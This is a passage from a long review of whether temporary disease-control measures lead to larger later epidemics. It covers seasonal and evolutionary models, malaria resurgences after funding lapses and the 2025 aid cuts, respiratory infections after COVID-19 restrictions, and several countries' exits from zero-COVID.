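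With R0 held at 2.2 all year, infections returned after every temporary measure but, as in the basic model, never peaked higher than in the unrestricted epidemic. When R0 instead fell from 2.2 in winter to 1.3 in summer, the wave after strict distancing could exceed the unrestricted epidemic in both its peak and the total number infected.

The season can greatly affect the size of an epidemic. In the basic model, if R0 stayed at 1.3, about 42 percent of people would catch the disease and infections would peak at 3 percent of the population. If it stayed at 2.2, 84 percent would catch it and infections would peak at 19 percent. Much of the spread in an unrestricted epidemic that starts in March happens while R0 is falling towards its summer value. A strict 20-week measure prevents those infections, but when it ends in mid-August, nearly everyone is still susceptible and R0 is about to rise.

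Neuwirth and Gruber (2022), in *Investigation of turning points in the effectiveness of Covid-19 social distancing*, found a similar pattern in a model of Austria and Slovenia. More distancing reduced deaths up to certain turning points, but beyond them it led to more deaths and infections over the whole epidemic.

The size of the seasonal effect for a real disease is much less certain. Kissler and colleagues had to infer the seasonal pattern from five years of American data on two coronaviruses that cause common colds. Their model leaves out age groups, geography and the reopening of schools in autumn. NCRC, a Johns Hopkins service that reviewed COVID-19 research, noted that the long-term projections depended heavily on quantities that were still unknown, such as how long immunity lasts.

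Choosing the end date carefully may reduce the seasonal problem. In the seasonal simulations by Hollingsworth and colleagues, the date on which control ended mattered more than its start date or its length. With an R0 of 10, one year of control led to a maximum RCI of about 1.7 if it ended on day 515 and about 1.4 if it ended on day 700. The best time to stop was shortly after the yearly peak in transmission. The end date mattered this much even though transmission varied by only 2 percent around its average, and it mattered more when the seasonal variation was stronger.

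### A pathogen that becomes more infectious

A measure may also give a pathogen time to change. Lamata-Otín, Arenas and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between evolutionary and epidemic time scales challenges the outcome of control policies*, added one feature to the basic model. Each infected person carries a strain with its own infectiousness, λ, the probability of infecting a susceptible contact. Small random mutations raise or lower λ with equal probability, so the strains gradually become more varied. The more infectious strains infect more people, and the average rises. Early in an unrestricted epidemic it follows

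average λ = λ0 + ½·k·D·t²

where λ0 is the starting value, k is the number of contacts per day and D measures how fast mutations spread the strains apart.

In the main simulations, R0 starts at 2 and restrictions lower the reproduction number by 40 percent. Longer restrictions always mean a lower peak if the pathogen does not evolve. If it evolves fast enough, the peak rises with the length of the restrictions up to a critical duration, then falls. Restrictions that end near this duration lead to a higher peak than no restrictions, and they have to last well beyond it to help. Short restrictions can also increase the total number of infections.

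Two opposing effects determine the critical duration. For measures that reduce transmission, one more day of restrictions changes the later peak by approximately

−(1 − ε)·γ·i + R′·ln(R·s)/R²

Here ε is the share of transmission that remains under restrictions, 0.6 in this case. R is the reproduction number the evolved pathogen would have without restrictions in a fully susceptible population, and R′ is its increase per day. The negative term is the daily fall in the potential peak as people recover and become immune, as in the basic model. The positive term is the effect of evolution. When few people are infected, hardly anyone recovers, so the effect of evolution is larger and each extra day of restrictions makes the later peak higher. As infections increase, the effect of immunity becomes larger, and from then on each extra day makes the later peak lower.

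In this model, restrictions slow the pathogen's evolution, because fewer contacts give the more infectious strains fewer chances to spread. But infections also grow more slowly, so the pathogen has more time to change before the population becomes immune. Drugs that shorten the infectious period reduce infections without slowing the rise in infectiousness, so after a long programme the second wave can be higher than after equally long distancing.

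The result requires fast evolution. At one mutation rate that Lamata-Otín and colleagues use, the average strain becomes about 38 percent more infectious over 60 days of restrictions. They did not estimate this rate from any real pathogen. Below a critical mutation rate, restrictions of a given length lower the peak as usual.

More infectious strains may also evolve more easily in the model than in reality. Greater infectiousness has no biological drawback in the model, such as making people so ill that they stay at home. The equations treat the number of infected people as a continuous quantity, so strains diversify just as quickly when very few people are infected. In a real population with only a few hundred cases, a rare and highly infectious strain may never arise, or it may die out by chance. Leaving out chance matters most for strict early measures, which keep the number of cases low.

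Some of the other assumptions matter less. The pattern persisted when Lamata-Otín and colleagues changed R0, the start date and the strength of the restrictions, and when they made harmful mutations moderately less likely than harmless ones, although stricter measures made the excess smaller.

### When a delayed infection is less dangerous

A measure that leads to more infections can still save lives if a treatment arrives before the later wave. Suppose control leads to 1.4 times as many infections, all of them after the treatment becomes available. If all infections without control would have come before the treatment, control saves lives if the treatment lowers the risk of death by more than 29 percent. If half of the infections without control would have come after the treatment became available, it must lower the risk by more than 44 percent.

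Delay therefore helps most in a new epidemic, where an unrestricted wave may pass within months, before a drug or vaccine can be developed. Kissler and colleagues found that a drug that halved the share of patients needing hospital care would help about as much as doubling the number of intensive care beds. They also warned that drugs and vaccines would take months at best to develop and bring into wide use. With an established disease, infections are spread over many years, so a new treatment would reach many of the patients even without control.

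A vaccine further strengthens the case for delay, because it can prevent the later wave as well as make it milder. Vaccination prevents the most illness among people who have not yet caught the disease, and restrictions keep more people in that group. *Model-informed COVID-19 exit strategy with projections of SARS-CoV-2 infections generated by variants* examines the combination of restrictions and vaccination in South Korea, where few people had caught the virus by September 2021. It projected that, assuming the Delta variant, easing restrictions gradually over more than four months alongside the planned vaccinations would keep severe cases manageable until the end of 2022.

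The higher peak that Castioni and colleagues found after some vaccination campaigns does not necessarily mean more deaths. In their more detailed COVID-19 model, vaccinated people who lose their protection against infection are still protected against severe illness. The campaigns that prevented the most deaths started before the first peak, moved fast and prioritized old people, while those that lowered the next peak the most started later and prevented fewer deaths.

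Delay can also make an infection more dangerous. If the later wave overwhelms hospitals, patients may not receive treatment that would otherwise be available. People are also older when they catch a delayed infection, and some diseases are worse in adults. Rubella is usually mild in children, but infection during pregnancy can severely harm the unborn child. Hollingsworth and colleagues point out that vaccinating only part of a population against rubella can raise the average age of infection, so more women catch it during their childbearing years even as total infections fall.

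## Malaria and respiratory infections after control ended

Malaria has the longest record of what happens when people stop controlling an established disease. In most documented cases, it rose back towards its old level. The best evidence that it can exceed that level comes from placebo-controlled trials in young children.

### How far malaria came back

Cohen and colleagues searched the literature for places where control had reduced malaria and cases had then risen for more than one season. They found 75 such resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Published accounts attributed 91 percent of them at least partly to a weakened control programme, 59 percent to conditions that favoured transmission, such as migration or new irrigation, and 32 percent to resistance to drugs or insecticides. Lack of money was the most common reason given for the weakening, and in 17 cases control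 was stopped deliberately.

These percentages are based mostly on opinion. Only 16 percent of the 273 causes suggested in the accounts came with in-depth analysis. Weakened programmes made up 60 percent of that group, so the main conclusion still holds. But the review includes only places where malaria came back, so it cannot show how often that happens after control ends.

A resurgence in this sense can also be small. Judging how far malaria returned takes a figure from before control, which few places have. Cohen and colleagues give these:

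| Place and measure | Before control | Low point | After control weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garki, Nigeria, share of people infected | About 50% | Under 5% | About 50% |
| Zanzibar, share of people infected | 76% (1957) | Under 5% (1967) | 54% on one island (1973) |
| India, cases a year | About 100 million (early 20th century) | About 100,000 (1965) | 6 million (1976) |
| Sri Lanka, cases a year | 2.8 million (1946) | 17 (1963) | 538,000 (1969) |
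| China, cases a year | 6.8 million (1954) | 1.58 million (1959) | 10 million (1960) |

The clearest snap-back happened in Garki, Nigeria. *Measuring changes in transmission of neglected tropical diseases, malaria, and enteric pathogens* describes a trial that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Nigerian government ran in 22 villages there from 1970 to 1976. They sprayed houses and gave the whole population antimalarial drugs in 1972 and 1973, leaving some villages untreated as controls. After they stopped, infection quickly returned to its old level. However, the trial is a weak test for a rebound, because adults already had strong immunity before 1972 that two years of protection may not have erased. The project also gave chloroquine to young children and people with fever in 1974 and 1975, which could have hidden some extra illness.

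Malaria's return in India was far from complete. USAID had supplied the insecticide DDT for an eradication programme at the end of the 1950s. When that commitment ended, India could neither buy nor make enough, and in 1965–66 its supply was more than 30 percent short. Cases rose sixtyfold by 1976 but were still only about 6 percent of the estimated level early in the century. Malaria's return in Sri Lanka was also partial. The country had stopped spraying, in line with WHO guidance for places where transmission seemed to have stopped. At the time, its surveillance was weak and people were moving for mining and farm work.

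China is the only country in the table that exceeded its earlier figure. But the jump followed natural disasters, which might have caused an epidemic even without malaria control in the 1950s. Five years of partial control also left little time for immunity to fade.

Lost immunity is a more plausible factor in the highlands of Madagascar. An eradication campaign had confined malaria to a few places by 1960, and by 1979 the authorities had closed even the centres that provided preventive drugs and treatment. Incidence then rose fast until renewed DDT spraying reduced it. Many people under 20 would have had almost no exposure to malaria, so the same number of infections could have caused more illness than before the campaign. Cohen and colleagues give no count of illness from before the campaign to compare with the later epidemic, and the lack of treatment would have made the epidemic deadlier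 even if immunity had not declined.

### Children who outgrow their protection

Many programmes protect children against malaria only up to a certain age. These children may miss the early infections that build immunity and fall ill later instead. Greenwood and colleagues call this "delayed malaria".

The clearest example comes from Tanzania, where infants received a weekly preventive drug during their first year. They had fewer episodes of malaria than the placebo group that year but twice as many the next, according to *The promise and potential challenges of intermittent preventive treatment for malaria*. By age four, the treated children had had slightly more episodes of uncomplicated malaria in total than the placebo group, but fewer episodes of severe malaria. Whether this counts as a rebound in total harm depends on how much weight the severe cases get.

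Other trials found smaller effects. Greenwood and colleagues report that after a season of preventive drugs, children in Burkina Faso had 12 percent more malaria the next year than children who had received a placebo. In Mali the excess was 9 percent and could have been due to chance. In both countries the drugs had prevented far more cases than the extra ones that followed. In The Gambia, children who took preventive drugs from the age of three months to five years had more malaria in the year after stopping. Deaths did not clearly increase over the next five years, but there were too few deaths to rule out a small effect.

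The way protection ends seems to matter. Drugs stop working soon after the last dose, whereas a treated bed net wears out gradually and lets through some mild infections that may rebuild immunity. *Advances in population-based interventions to control falciparum malaria* cites a bed net programme that cut deaths by 22 percent at first. Six years later, death rates were practically the same in both groups, so the early gain had not led to more deaths later. In Uganda, infants who took a preventive drug every four weeks had less malaria than those who took it every twelve weeks, and they still had less in the year after both groups stopped. Greenwood and colleagues think the most important factor is whether transmission in the surrounding community has fallen in the meantime.

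### Bioko Island in 2024

Most historical malaria resurgences took place where surveillance was poor. *Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island* (Galick, Hergott and colleagues, 2025) draws on monthly case reports and annual household surveys from before, during and after a funding gap. Bioko, part of Equatorial Guinea, has about 270,000 people and has relied on indoor spraying since 2004. In 2024, most prevention stopped until July while funding negotiations dragged on. Clinics continued to diagnose and treat patients, and pregnant women still received nets. Spraying resumed in late September.

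The island recorded 15,121 confirmed cases that year, 41 percent more than the average for 2021 to 2023. Some of the increase might have happened anyway. Galick and colleagues projected earlier trends and estimated that uninterrupted control would have averted 25 percent of the year's cases, with a plausible range of 12 to 36 percent. By that estimate, the gap raised Bioko's count by about a third, from about 11,300 cases. The share of people infected rose from 12.9 to 15.9 percent, a level last seen about ten years earlier.

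By the end of the year, monthly cases had fallen to about what the model predicted for a year with no interruption. A new public hospital had opened in January 2024 and might have increased the number of cases reported, but cases fell there too once spraying resumed, which helps to rule out increased reporting as the explanation for the rise. Almost all of the measured rise in infections was in the district around the capital. In two smaller districts, the surveys found fewer infections than the earlier trend predicted, though chance could explain that.

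Bioko's results show how much harm a lapse does compared with continued control. They don't show whether malaria would eventually have exceeded its pre-2004 level, because the gap was short and treatment never stopped. In Uganda, a longer halt to spraying led to a larger resurgence, which also receded after spraying resumed.

### The aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the US government paused all foreign aid, and it later cancelled most of USAID's programmes. The United States had provided an average of 37 percent of the world's malaria programme funding from 2010 to 2023 (Reuters, 2025). Other donors also cut back, and global health aid fell by $4.2 billion, or 13 percent, in 2025, according to preliminary figures in *Debt relief and remittances can offset foreign aid cuts for most countries* (2026). By April 2025, the cuts had delayed 40 percent of planned bed net campaigns (Osoro and Hill,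 2025, *African leaders and regional institutions*). Congress later restored some of the money, approving about $805 million for bilateral malaria work in 2026, in line with earlier years, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*.

Zimbabwe has had one of the sharpest recorded increases. It had about 17,000 cases and 34 deaths from January to April 2024, and roughly twice as many of each in the same months of 2025. By mid-April 2026 it had recorded over 65,000 cases and 174 deaths that year. These figures come from Save the Children's *Aid Cuts Threaten Zimbabwe’s Malaria Gains* (2026). The charity helped run the country's largest malaria programme, which aid cuts ended early, so it has a stake in how the increase is explained. It reports shortages of nets, late spraying and weaker surveillance. Heavy rain also helped malaria spread, according to DevelopmentAid's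 *Aid cuts reverse Zimbabwe's malaria gains as cases and deaths surge*.

In neighbouring Botswana, malaria cases rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025 and deaths rose from 2 to 16, according to allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases* (2026). President Duma Boko called this a reminder of how fast malaria returns when prevention lapses. But the 2024 count was so low that a single wet season could account for much of the rise.

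The link to the cuts is more direct in northern Cameroon, where 2,105 of 2,354 US-funded community health workers stopped working. In the Far North region, recorded malaria deaths had fallen from 1,519 in 2020 to 653 in 2024. A regional health official told Reuters that the malaria mortality rate then rose from 8 to 15 percent in the first half of 2025, though the government had not yet published its data. The health workers had been finding patients early, and the region also lacked an injectable drug for severe malaria for much of the year. Deaths can therefore rise quickly even if the number of infections hardly changes.

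Malaria declined elsewhere. Burkina Faso reported 32 percent fewer cases and 44 percent fewer deaths in 2025 than in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). In Malawi, cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026. The head of the national programme credited bed nets handed out in 2024 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026). Nets last for several years, so a country that had just distributed them could lose funding without an immediate increase in malaria.

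Comparing 2025 with 2024 is also a poor way to isolate the effect of the cuts, because malaria was already rising. WHO estimates 282 million cases worldwide in 2024, about 9 million more than in 2023. Cases in Ethiopia rose from under one million in 2019 to over ten million in 2024. *Prioritising in a crisis* (Chestnutt, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this increase to a combination of threats.

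No global estimate of the cuts' effect on malaria is available yet. The malaria trends in The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* (2026) end in 2024, although the report describes drug shortages and late spraying in 2025. An internal USAID memo forecast 71,000 to 166,000 additional deaths a year, but the data are too patchy to test that forecast. The cuts also stalled national malaria surveys planned for Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria. Where clinics test fewer people, reported cases may fall while infections rise.

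### Respiratory infections after COVID-19 restrictions

The restrictions against COVID-19 also suppressed many other infections that spread from person to person. In *The impact of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions on the future dynamics of endemic infections* (2020), Baker, Park and colleagues forecast what would follow for influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections in babies. By the same reasoning as in the divorce effect, they expected large RSV outbreaks in the United States, probably peaking in the winter of 2021–22, with longer restrictions generally leading to larger outbreaks. They were less sure about influenza, because its return would also depend on how the virus evolved.

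RSV returned in force, as predicted, but its timing was more unusual than expected. The US had no RSV season in the winter of 2020–21. The virus then spread in the summer of 2021, and a second, early wave filled children's hospitals in the autumn of 2022. In Western Australia, Foley, Yeoh and colleagues found that RSV almost disappeared in the winter of 2020, then surged a few months later to a peak above that of a typical season. The median patient was about 18 months old, compared with at most about 12 months in earlier years, as one would expect if many toddlers had missed their first infection.

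Influenza rebounded less sharply at first, with a mild US season in 2021–22 and moderate ones in the next two years. The 2024–25 season had the highest rate of influenza hospitalisation since 2010–11, but infections missed in 2020 are unlikely to be the main cause, because influenza had already been circulating again for three seasons. No laboratory has confirmed a naturally occurring case of one type of influenza virus, the B/Yamagata lineage, since March 2020. The lineage may be gone for good, possibly as a result of the temporary control measures.

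Bacterial infections returned at different times. *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a frequent cause of pneumonia in schoolchildren, remained rare long after most restrictions had ended, then surged in parts of Europe and Asia in late 2023 and in the US in 2024. Severe infections with group A streptococcus, the bacterium behind scarlet fever, rose sharply in several European countries in late 2022. But in the US these infections had been increasing for years before the pandemic, and a more toxic strain had spread in England during the 2010s. Outbreaks of influenza and chickenpox, which make severe streptococcal infections more likely, may also have contributed.

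The US reported about 18,600 cases of whooping cough in 2019, about 2,100 in 2021 and about 35,000 in 2024, the most in a decade. Yet the total for 2020 to 2024 was roughly 54,000, about 40 percent lower than the total of about 92,000 for 2015 to 2019. The gap may narrow, since 2025 was another year with many cases. The comparison is also rough, because doctors miss many cases and how many they miss changes with testing.

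Similar sums for RSV are unreliable. After 2020, hospitals tested many more patients for several viruses at once, so a higher count does not necessarily mean more infections.

### The dispute over "immunity debt"

In 2021 a group of French paediatricians warned that children had built up an "immunity debt" during the restrictions. People have since used the phrase for two claims. One is that more people than usual were susceptible to particular infections because they had not been exposed to them recently. The other, for which there is no good evidence, is that a lack of infections weakens a person's immune system in general.

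The higher age of RSV patients supports the claim about susceptibility. Critics of the term have proposed that COVID-19 itself damaged children's defences. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2023) found in US health records that young children who had had COVID-19 were about 40 percent more likely to be diagnosed with RSV in 2022. Some of that difference could arise because families who see doctors more often get more diagnoses of both diseases. Prior COVID-19 cannot explain the surge in Western Australia in late 2020, when the state had hardly any COVID-19, but it may have added to later waves elsewhere.

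The whooping cough figures so far show no sign that all the missed infections have been made up, although the word "debt" implies that they must be and that the delay gains nothing. For RSV, delay can be an advantage, because the infection is most dangerous in the first months of life and toddlers usually cope with it better. But mothers who have not met the virus recently may pass fewer antibodies to their babies, and a crowded hospital is dangerous for children of any age. Even if the susceptibility claim is right, it does not settle whether the restrictions did more harm than good.

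### What malaria control needs before it ends

A low number of cases is a poor reason to end malaria control. The Huai River Basin in central China had reduced malaria to below one case per 10,000 people by 1987. *Lessons from failure to success on malaria elimination* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yongcheng, a city in the region, spent nothing on malaria control from 1992 to 2002 and lost most of its trained staff. Cases stayed low for more than a decade, but the mosquito that carries the parasite was still common. Malaria returned in 2003 and peaked in 2006. By then doctors had so little practice with the disease that patients in Yongcheng waited six days on average for a diagnosis, and one waited 66 days.

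Cohen and colleagues conclude that control must continue until an area has lost its intrinsic potential for transmission. Better housing, rising incomes and stronger health services can reduce that potential, but usually over decades. Control needs funding until then, and donors often leave because a programme has worked. In Thailand, foreign support for malaria control ended in 1970, after the share of positive blood tests had dropped to 1.7 percent. Six years later the share was 8 percent. In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of spraying cut infections to 2 percent or less of the population. The local government then took over the programme, which cost as much as the district's entire health budget, and stopped spraying.

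Taiwan avoided a rebound in malaria even though it started with high transmission potential and depended on donors. Cohen and colleagues recommend running malaria control like childhood vaccination, as a routine service with a long-term budget that does not depend on how many people are ill. Greenwood and colleagues suggest giving children a new bed net and easy access to treatment when they become too old for a preventive drug.

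After its lapse in malaria control, Yongcheng spent about 25 times as much per year on the disease from 2007 to 2009, adjusted for inflation, as it had before the cuts. The Huai River Basin has had no locally acquired case since the end of 2012, and China still funds surveillance there. Clinics must report a case within one day, and health officials must investigate it within three days and act to stop it spreading within seven.

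## How countries left strict COVID-19 controls

A few governments kept COVID-19 close to zero for most of 2020 and 2021. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists five that openly set out to do so: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. It compares countries by excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal conditions. Adjusted for age, excess mortality over the two years averaged −2.1 per 100,000 people in those five and 166.5 in 188 other countries.

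When these governments relaxed their controls, hardly anyone had immunity from infection, much as in Sydney in March 1919. But they did so at different speeds, in different seasons and with different shares of old people vaccinated. Their exits are therefore a natural experiment in exit conditions, the conditions that must be met before a government lifts a measure. The comparison also includes Hong Kong, which aimed at elimination too, and South Korea, which kept infections low without ever declaring that goal.

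### China in December 2022

China eased its rules slightly on 11 November 2022 and dropped most of them on 7 December. Its disease control agency was testing a panel of 420,000 people in 22 provinces. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes from the results that roughly 90 percent of the population caught the virus in the 35 days from 16 December. Some people may have been counted twice, but the wave was certainly fast, and it had subsided by February.

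Chinese hospitals recorded about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of January. That count leaves out everyone who died at home, and China has not published the monthly death records that would show the full toll. Researchers therefore had to estimate how many people died and how many would normally have died. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed these estimates in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* and found four that were national, ranging from 0.71 to 1.87 million excess deaths.

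The lowest estimate of excess deaths in China comes from *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023), which is based on how often people searched the internet for words such as "cremation". The highest is in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which combines similar searches with obituaries from three universities. Jha, Brown and colleagues asked 8,004 adults about deaths in their families for *Excess deaths in China during SARS-CoV-2 viral waves in 2022–2023* (2024). Raphson and Lipsitch used obituaries from Chinese academic institutions.

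| Study | Deaths covered | Rise above the expected level | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | All ages, December to February | 32% | 0.71 million |
| Raphson and Lipsitch | City residents, December and January | Not given | 0.92 million |
| Jha and colleagues | Ages 60 and over, December and January | 100% | 1.35 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | Ages 30 and over, December and January | 144% | 1.87 million |

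Fung and colleagues attribute the low figure in Huang's study to its high count of expected deaths, 2.2 million compared with 1.3 million in Xiao's. But Huang's count covers three months and Xiao's covers two, so the monthly averages are close, at about 0.73 million and 0.65 million. The studies differ much more on how far deaths rose. Even in December and January alone, Huang's figures imply a rise of only about 45 percent.

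Fung and colleagues rate all four national estimates as having a high risk of bias, with scores below 6 out of 10. Xiao's estimate starts from 203 deaths among current and retired university staff, who were older than the average Chinese person but had better health care. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 4.43 million. Jha's estimate is based on a survey that about 4 percent of the people invited completed, which recorded about 50 deaths where 24 were expected. Huang's estimate assumes that people searched for funeral terms in the same way before and during the pandemic.

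Two studies scored 10 out of 10 because they used official death records, but each covers only a small part of Shanghai. Deaths rose by 154 percent in one town and by 174 percent in one district. These increases favour the higher national estimates, unless Shanghai was hit unusually hard. The district's expected deaths also come almost entirely from the zero-COVID years, when fewer people than usual may have died. Jha and colleagues also point to China's official yearly death totals, which averaged 10.0 million from 2018 to 2020, then reached 10.4 million in 2022 and 11.1 million in 2023. These totals are consistent with a toll of around a million, though an ageing population would have raised them anyway.

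The speed of the wave probably added to the deaths. Du and colleagues used a model to estimate 1.41 million deaths from COVID-19. Their estimate rises to 2.11 million if the risk of dying more than tripled during the three days when most people tested positive, as it did when Hong Kong's hospitals were overwhelmed.

### Whether China's wave was a rebound

Huang and colleagues also estimate that 1.48 million fewer people died during the 35 months of zero-COVID than would have at 2018 and 2019 death rates. They subtract the 0.71 million excess deaths after the exit and conclude that delaying the wave might have saved about 768,000 lives.

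There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of 1.48 million deaths avoided. About half of them fall in 2020, yet Raphson and Lipsitch chose their baseline on the grounds that China's death rate had not changed early in the pandemic. The search data also show 89,000 excess deaths in October 2022, before China lifted its controls. At the death risk implied by Du's figures, about 0.11 percent, that many deaths would have required some 80 million infections in a month when mass testing was finding a few thousand a day at most. If the search index can be wrong by that much in one month, the average of 42,000 deaths avoided per month could also be an error.

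Even if the sum is right, it compares China with a world without COVID-19, not with the no-measure path. On that path, the original virus would have spread through China in 2020, before anyone had a vaccine. The 1.48 million therefore does not account for the deaths that zero-COVID prevented by stopping that epidemic.

China's exit wave was probably not a rebound in total deaths. Other countries give a rough idea of what would have happened without strict controls, though most of them restricted contact too. They averaged 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000 people, but that figure covers only 2020 and 2021, and many had further waves in 2022. The four estimates for China's exit wave range from about 50 to 133 deaths per 100,000. The top of Xiao's confidence interval is about 314, still slightly below the 333 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 that the United States had reported by June 2023.

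When China lifted its controls in late 2022, more people were probably ill at the same time than would have been in an uncontrolled first wave. The virus was by then Omicron, which spreads far more easily than the original. In the simplest epidemic model, 30 percent of people are infected at the peak if R0 is 3, and over 60 percent if it is 8. Because the controls had delayed the epidemic, almost the whole country met Omicron without immunity from an earlier infection. Deaths were still lower than in such a first wave because Omicron was less deadly and most people had been vaccinated.

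Zero-COVID could have saved many lives overall and still have ended badly. Judging the exit itself requires comparing it with a better-prepared exit from the same policy. Du and colleagues estimate that the wave killed 1.41 million people, 0.80 million of them over 80. They attribute its severity partly to vaccines that were only moderately effective, low vaccination coverage among the oldest people and a shortage of antiviral drugs. China could have reduced all three problems before December 2022.

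### Hong Kong, where the controls failed first

Omicron spread through Hong Kong in early 2022 while quarantine, isolation and distancing rules were still in force, so the city did not choose the timing of its wave. The city of about 7.5 million people recorded over two million cases. Xin, Law and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths*, estimate 13,500 excess deaths in 2022, or 27 percent more deaths than expected. People aged 80 or over accounted for 68 percent of the excess deaths.

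In Hong Kong, vaccines had been available for about a year, and over 70 percent of the population had been vaccinated before Omicron became dominant. But only 49 percent of people over 60 had received two doses by March 2022, compared with 90 percent in Australia. During the worst 52 days of each place's Omicron wave, Hong Kong reported 1,166 deaths per million people and Australia reported 137, according to Du and colleagues.

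Vaccination explains only part of that gap. Hong Kong has a larger share of old people, its wave coincided with family gatherings for the Lunar New Year, and its hospitals could not cope. The share of known cases who died tripled in the peak weeks. But data from within the city also suggest that vaccination mattered. Cao, Li and colleagues report in *The shift of percent excess mortality* (2023) that 96 percent of those who died between early January and late March were 60 or older, and about 70 percent of this older group were unvaccinated. Very frail people may have been less likely to get vaccinated, which would exaggerate the vaccine's apparent effect, but probably not by enough to explain a contrast this large.

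The reason so many old people were unvaccinated is less clear. Cao and colleagues suggest exaggerated fears of side effects and weak promotion of the vaccines. The success of the controls may also have contributed, since people feel little urgency to get vaccinated against a disease that hardly anyone is catching. If so, a government takes a serious risk by waiting to protect old people until it is ready to lift a measure, because the measure can fail first.

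Researchers also disagree about how much Hong Kong gained from its two years with little COVID-19. *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality* estimates about 20 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected early in the pandemic. Xin and colleagues cite their earlier work, which found 1,800 extra deaths from other diseases in 2020, about 24 per 100,000, perhaps because people delayed seeking care.

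### Four exits in stages

Singapore, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand all relaxed their COVID-19 controls in steps, starting before Omicron spread widely there. Cao and colleagues estimated excess mortality in each country by comparing deaths in 2022 with a simple trend or average from earlier years.

| Country | Start of the exit | First big Omicron wave | Season | Average excess mortality in Cao's estimate |
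|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | August 2021 | February–April 2022 | Tropical, no winter | 24% |
| South Korea | November 2021 | February–May 2022 | Late winter and spring | 44% |
| Australia | October 2021 | January–March 2022 | Summer | 40% |
| New Zealand | December 2021 | February–April 2022 | Late summer and autumn | 9% |

The figure for Australia is far too high. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Provisional Mortality Statistics* (2022) recorded 44,331 deaths in those three months, 17.5 percent more than the average for earlier years. This still overstates the excess because the average ignores the growth and ageing of the population. For January to May 2022, the bureau's method gave 17 percent, while Actuaries Digital's *COVID-19* (2022) found 12 percent after allowing for such trends. The Actuaries Institute's *Excess mortality continues for March 2022* puts the excess for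 January to March at 13 percent.

Cao and colleagues also used a plain average for Australia, so that choice cannot explain the gap between their 40 percent and the bureau's 17.5 percent. To reach 40 percent, they would have needed an expected count of about 31,700 deaths, 6,000 fewer than the bureau's average. One possible cause, which nobody seems to have confirmed, is that the data for earlier years left out deaths handled by coroners. Coroners handled about 12 percent of the deaths in March 2022, and leaving such deaths out of the earlier years would raise the bureau's figure to about 34 percent.

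The other estimates may be more accurate. For Hong Kong, Cao and colleagues find excess mortality of 71 percent over three months, or roughly 8,900 deaths, which is consistent with the city's count of about 9,000 COVID-19 deaths in its spring wave. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (2026) supports New Zealand's low figure, ranking it lowest among the countries compared for 2020 to 2022. South Korea's estimate needs more caution because an unusually deadly January in 2018 raised the trend line for January. Cao and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why January 2022 shows fewer deaths than expected.

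New Zealand had the best-protected old people of the places for which Cao and colleagues give figures. By May 2022, 96.5 percent of those over 60 were fully vaccinated, and more than 90 percent of those over 70 had received a booster. But South Korea and Singapore had also vaccinated most of their old people, and their excess mortality was apparently much higher. Cao and colleagues point to crowded cities, multigenerational households and winter, though winter does not apply to Singapore. Singapore's excess mortality was about as high in its Delta wave of late 2021 as in its first Omicron wave, so Omicron's arrival cannot be the whole explanation there.

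Australia reopened its international borders in stages from November 2021. Western Australia reopened last, on 3 March 2022, and so avoided much of the first Omicron wave. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Measuring Australia's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic until December 2023* (2024) puts the state's excess mortality for 2022 at 7.1 percent, the lowest of any state or territory, compared with 11.7 percent nationally. In 2023 it was 5.2 percent, about the same as the national figure, so there is no sign that the deaths avoided in early 2022 were only delayed by a year. However, one isolated state is weak evidence, and Tasmania's excess mortality did not fall at all in 2023.

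The staged exits look less mild over a longer period. Australia had about 28,800 excess deaths in 2022 and 2023, or 1,100 per million people, compared with about 960 per million in China's wave by Jha's estimate. The two figures are not equivalent, since Australia has an older population and the Chinese figure covers only two months. Australia's deaths also put far less strain on hospitals at any one time than China's did, because they were spread over two years.

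Six places are too few to separate the possible causes. Australia and New Zealand combined high vaccination among old people, a summer start, low population density and a gradual reopening. China lifted nearly everything in winter, with many old people poorly protected and a less effective vaccine. No country combined a sudden exit with very high vaccination among old people, so nobody can tell from these cases how much reopening in stages helped beyond vaccination. Wealth and government quality also matter. Boyd and colleagues found that longer border closures went with lower excess mortality on islands but not elsewhere, and that the link on islands weakened once they adjusted for corruption. The case for vaccinating old people first is stronger than the rest because it does not depend only on comparing countries.

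### Dates, tests and triggers

New Zealand had one of the mildest exits, although the government had not planned it well. Its Royal Commission of Inquiry found in 2024 that the government had not made the best use of the "breathing room" between June 2020 and August 2021, as The Spinoff reported. When the Delta variant escaped control in Auckland, officials had no alternative strategy ready. In its second report, in 2026, the commission called the transition "far from smooth" and said that Auckland's lockdown at the end of 2021 went on longer than necessary, according to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026). It recommended that governments present any elimination strategy as temporary from the start. A Cabinet paper released by the prime minister's department, DPMC (2025), shows that ministers were still deciding in March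 2022 what to do after the Omicron peak.

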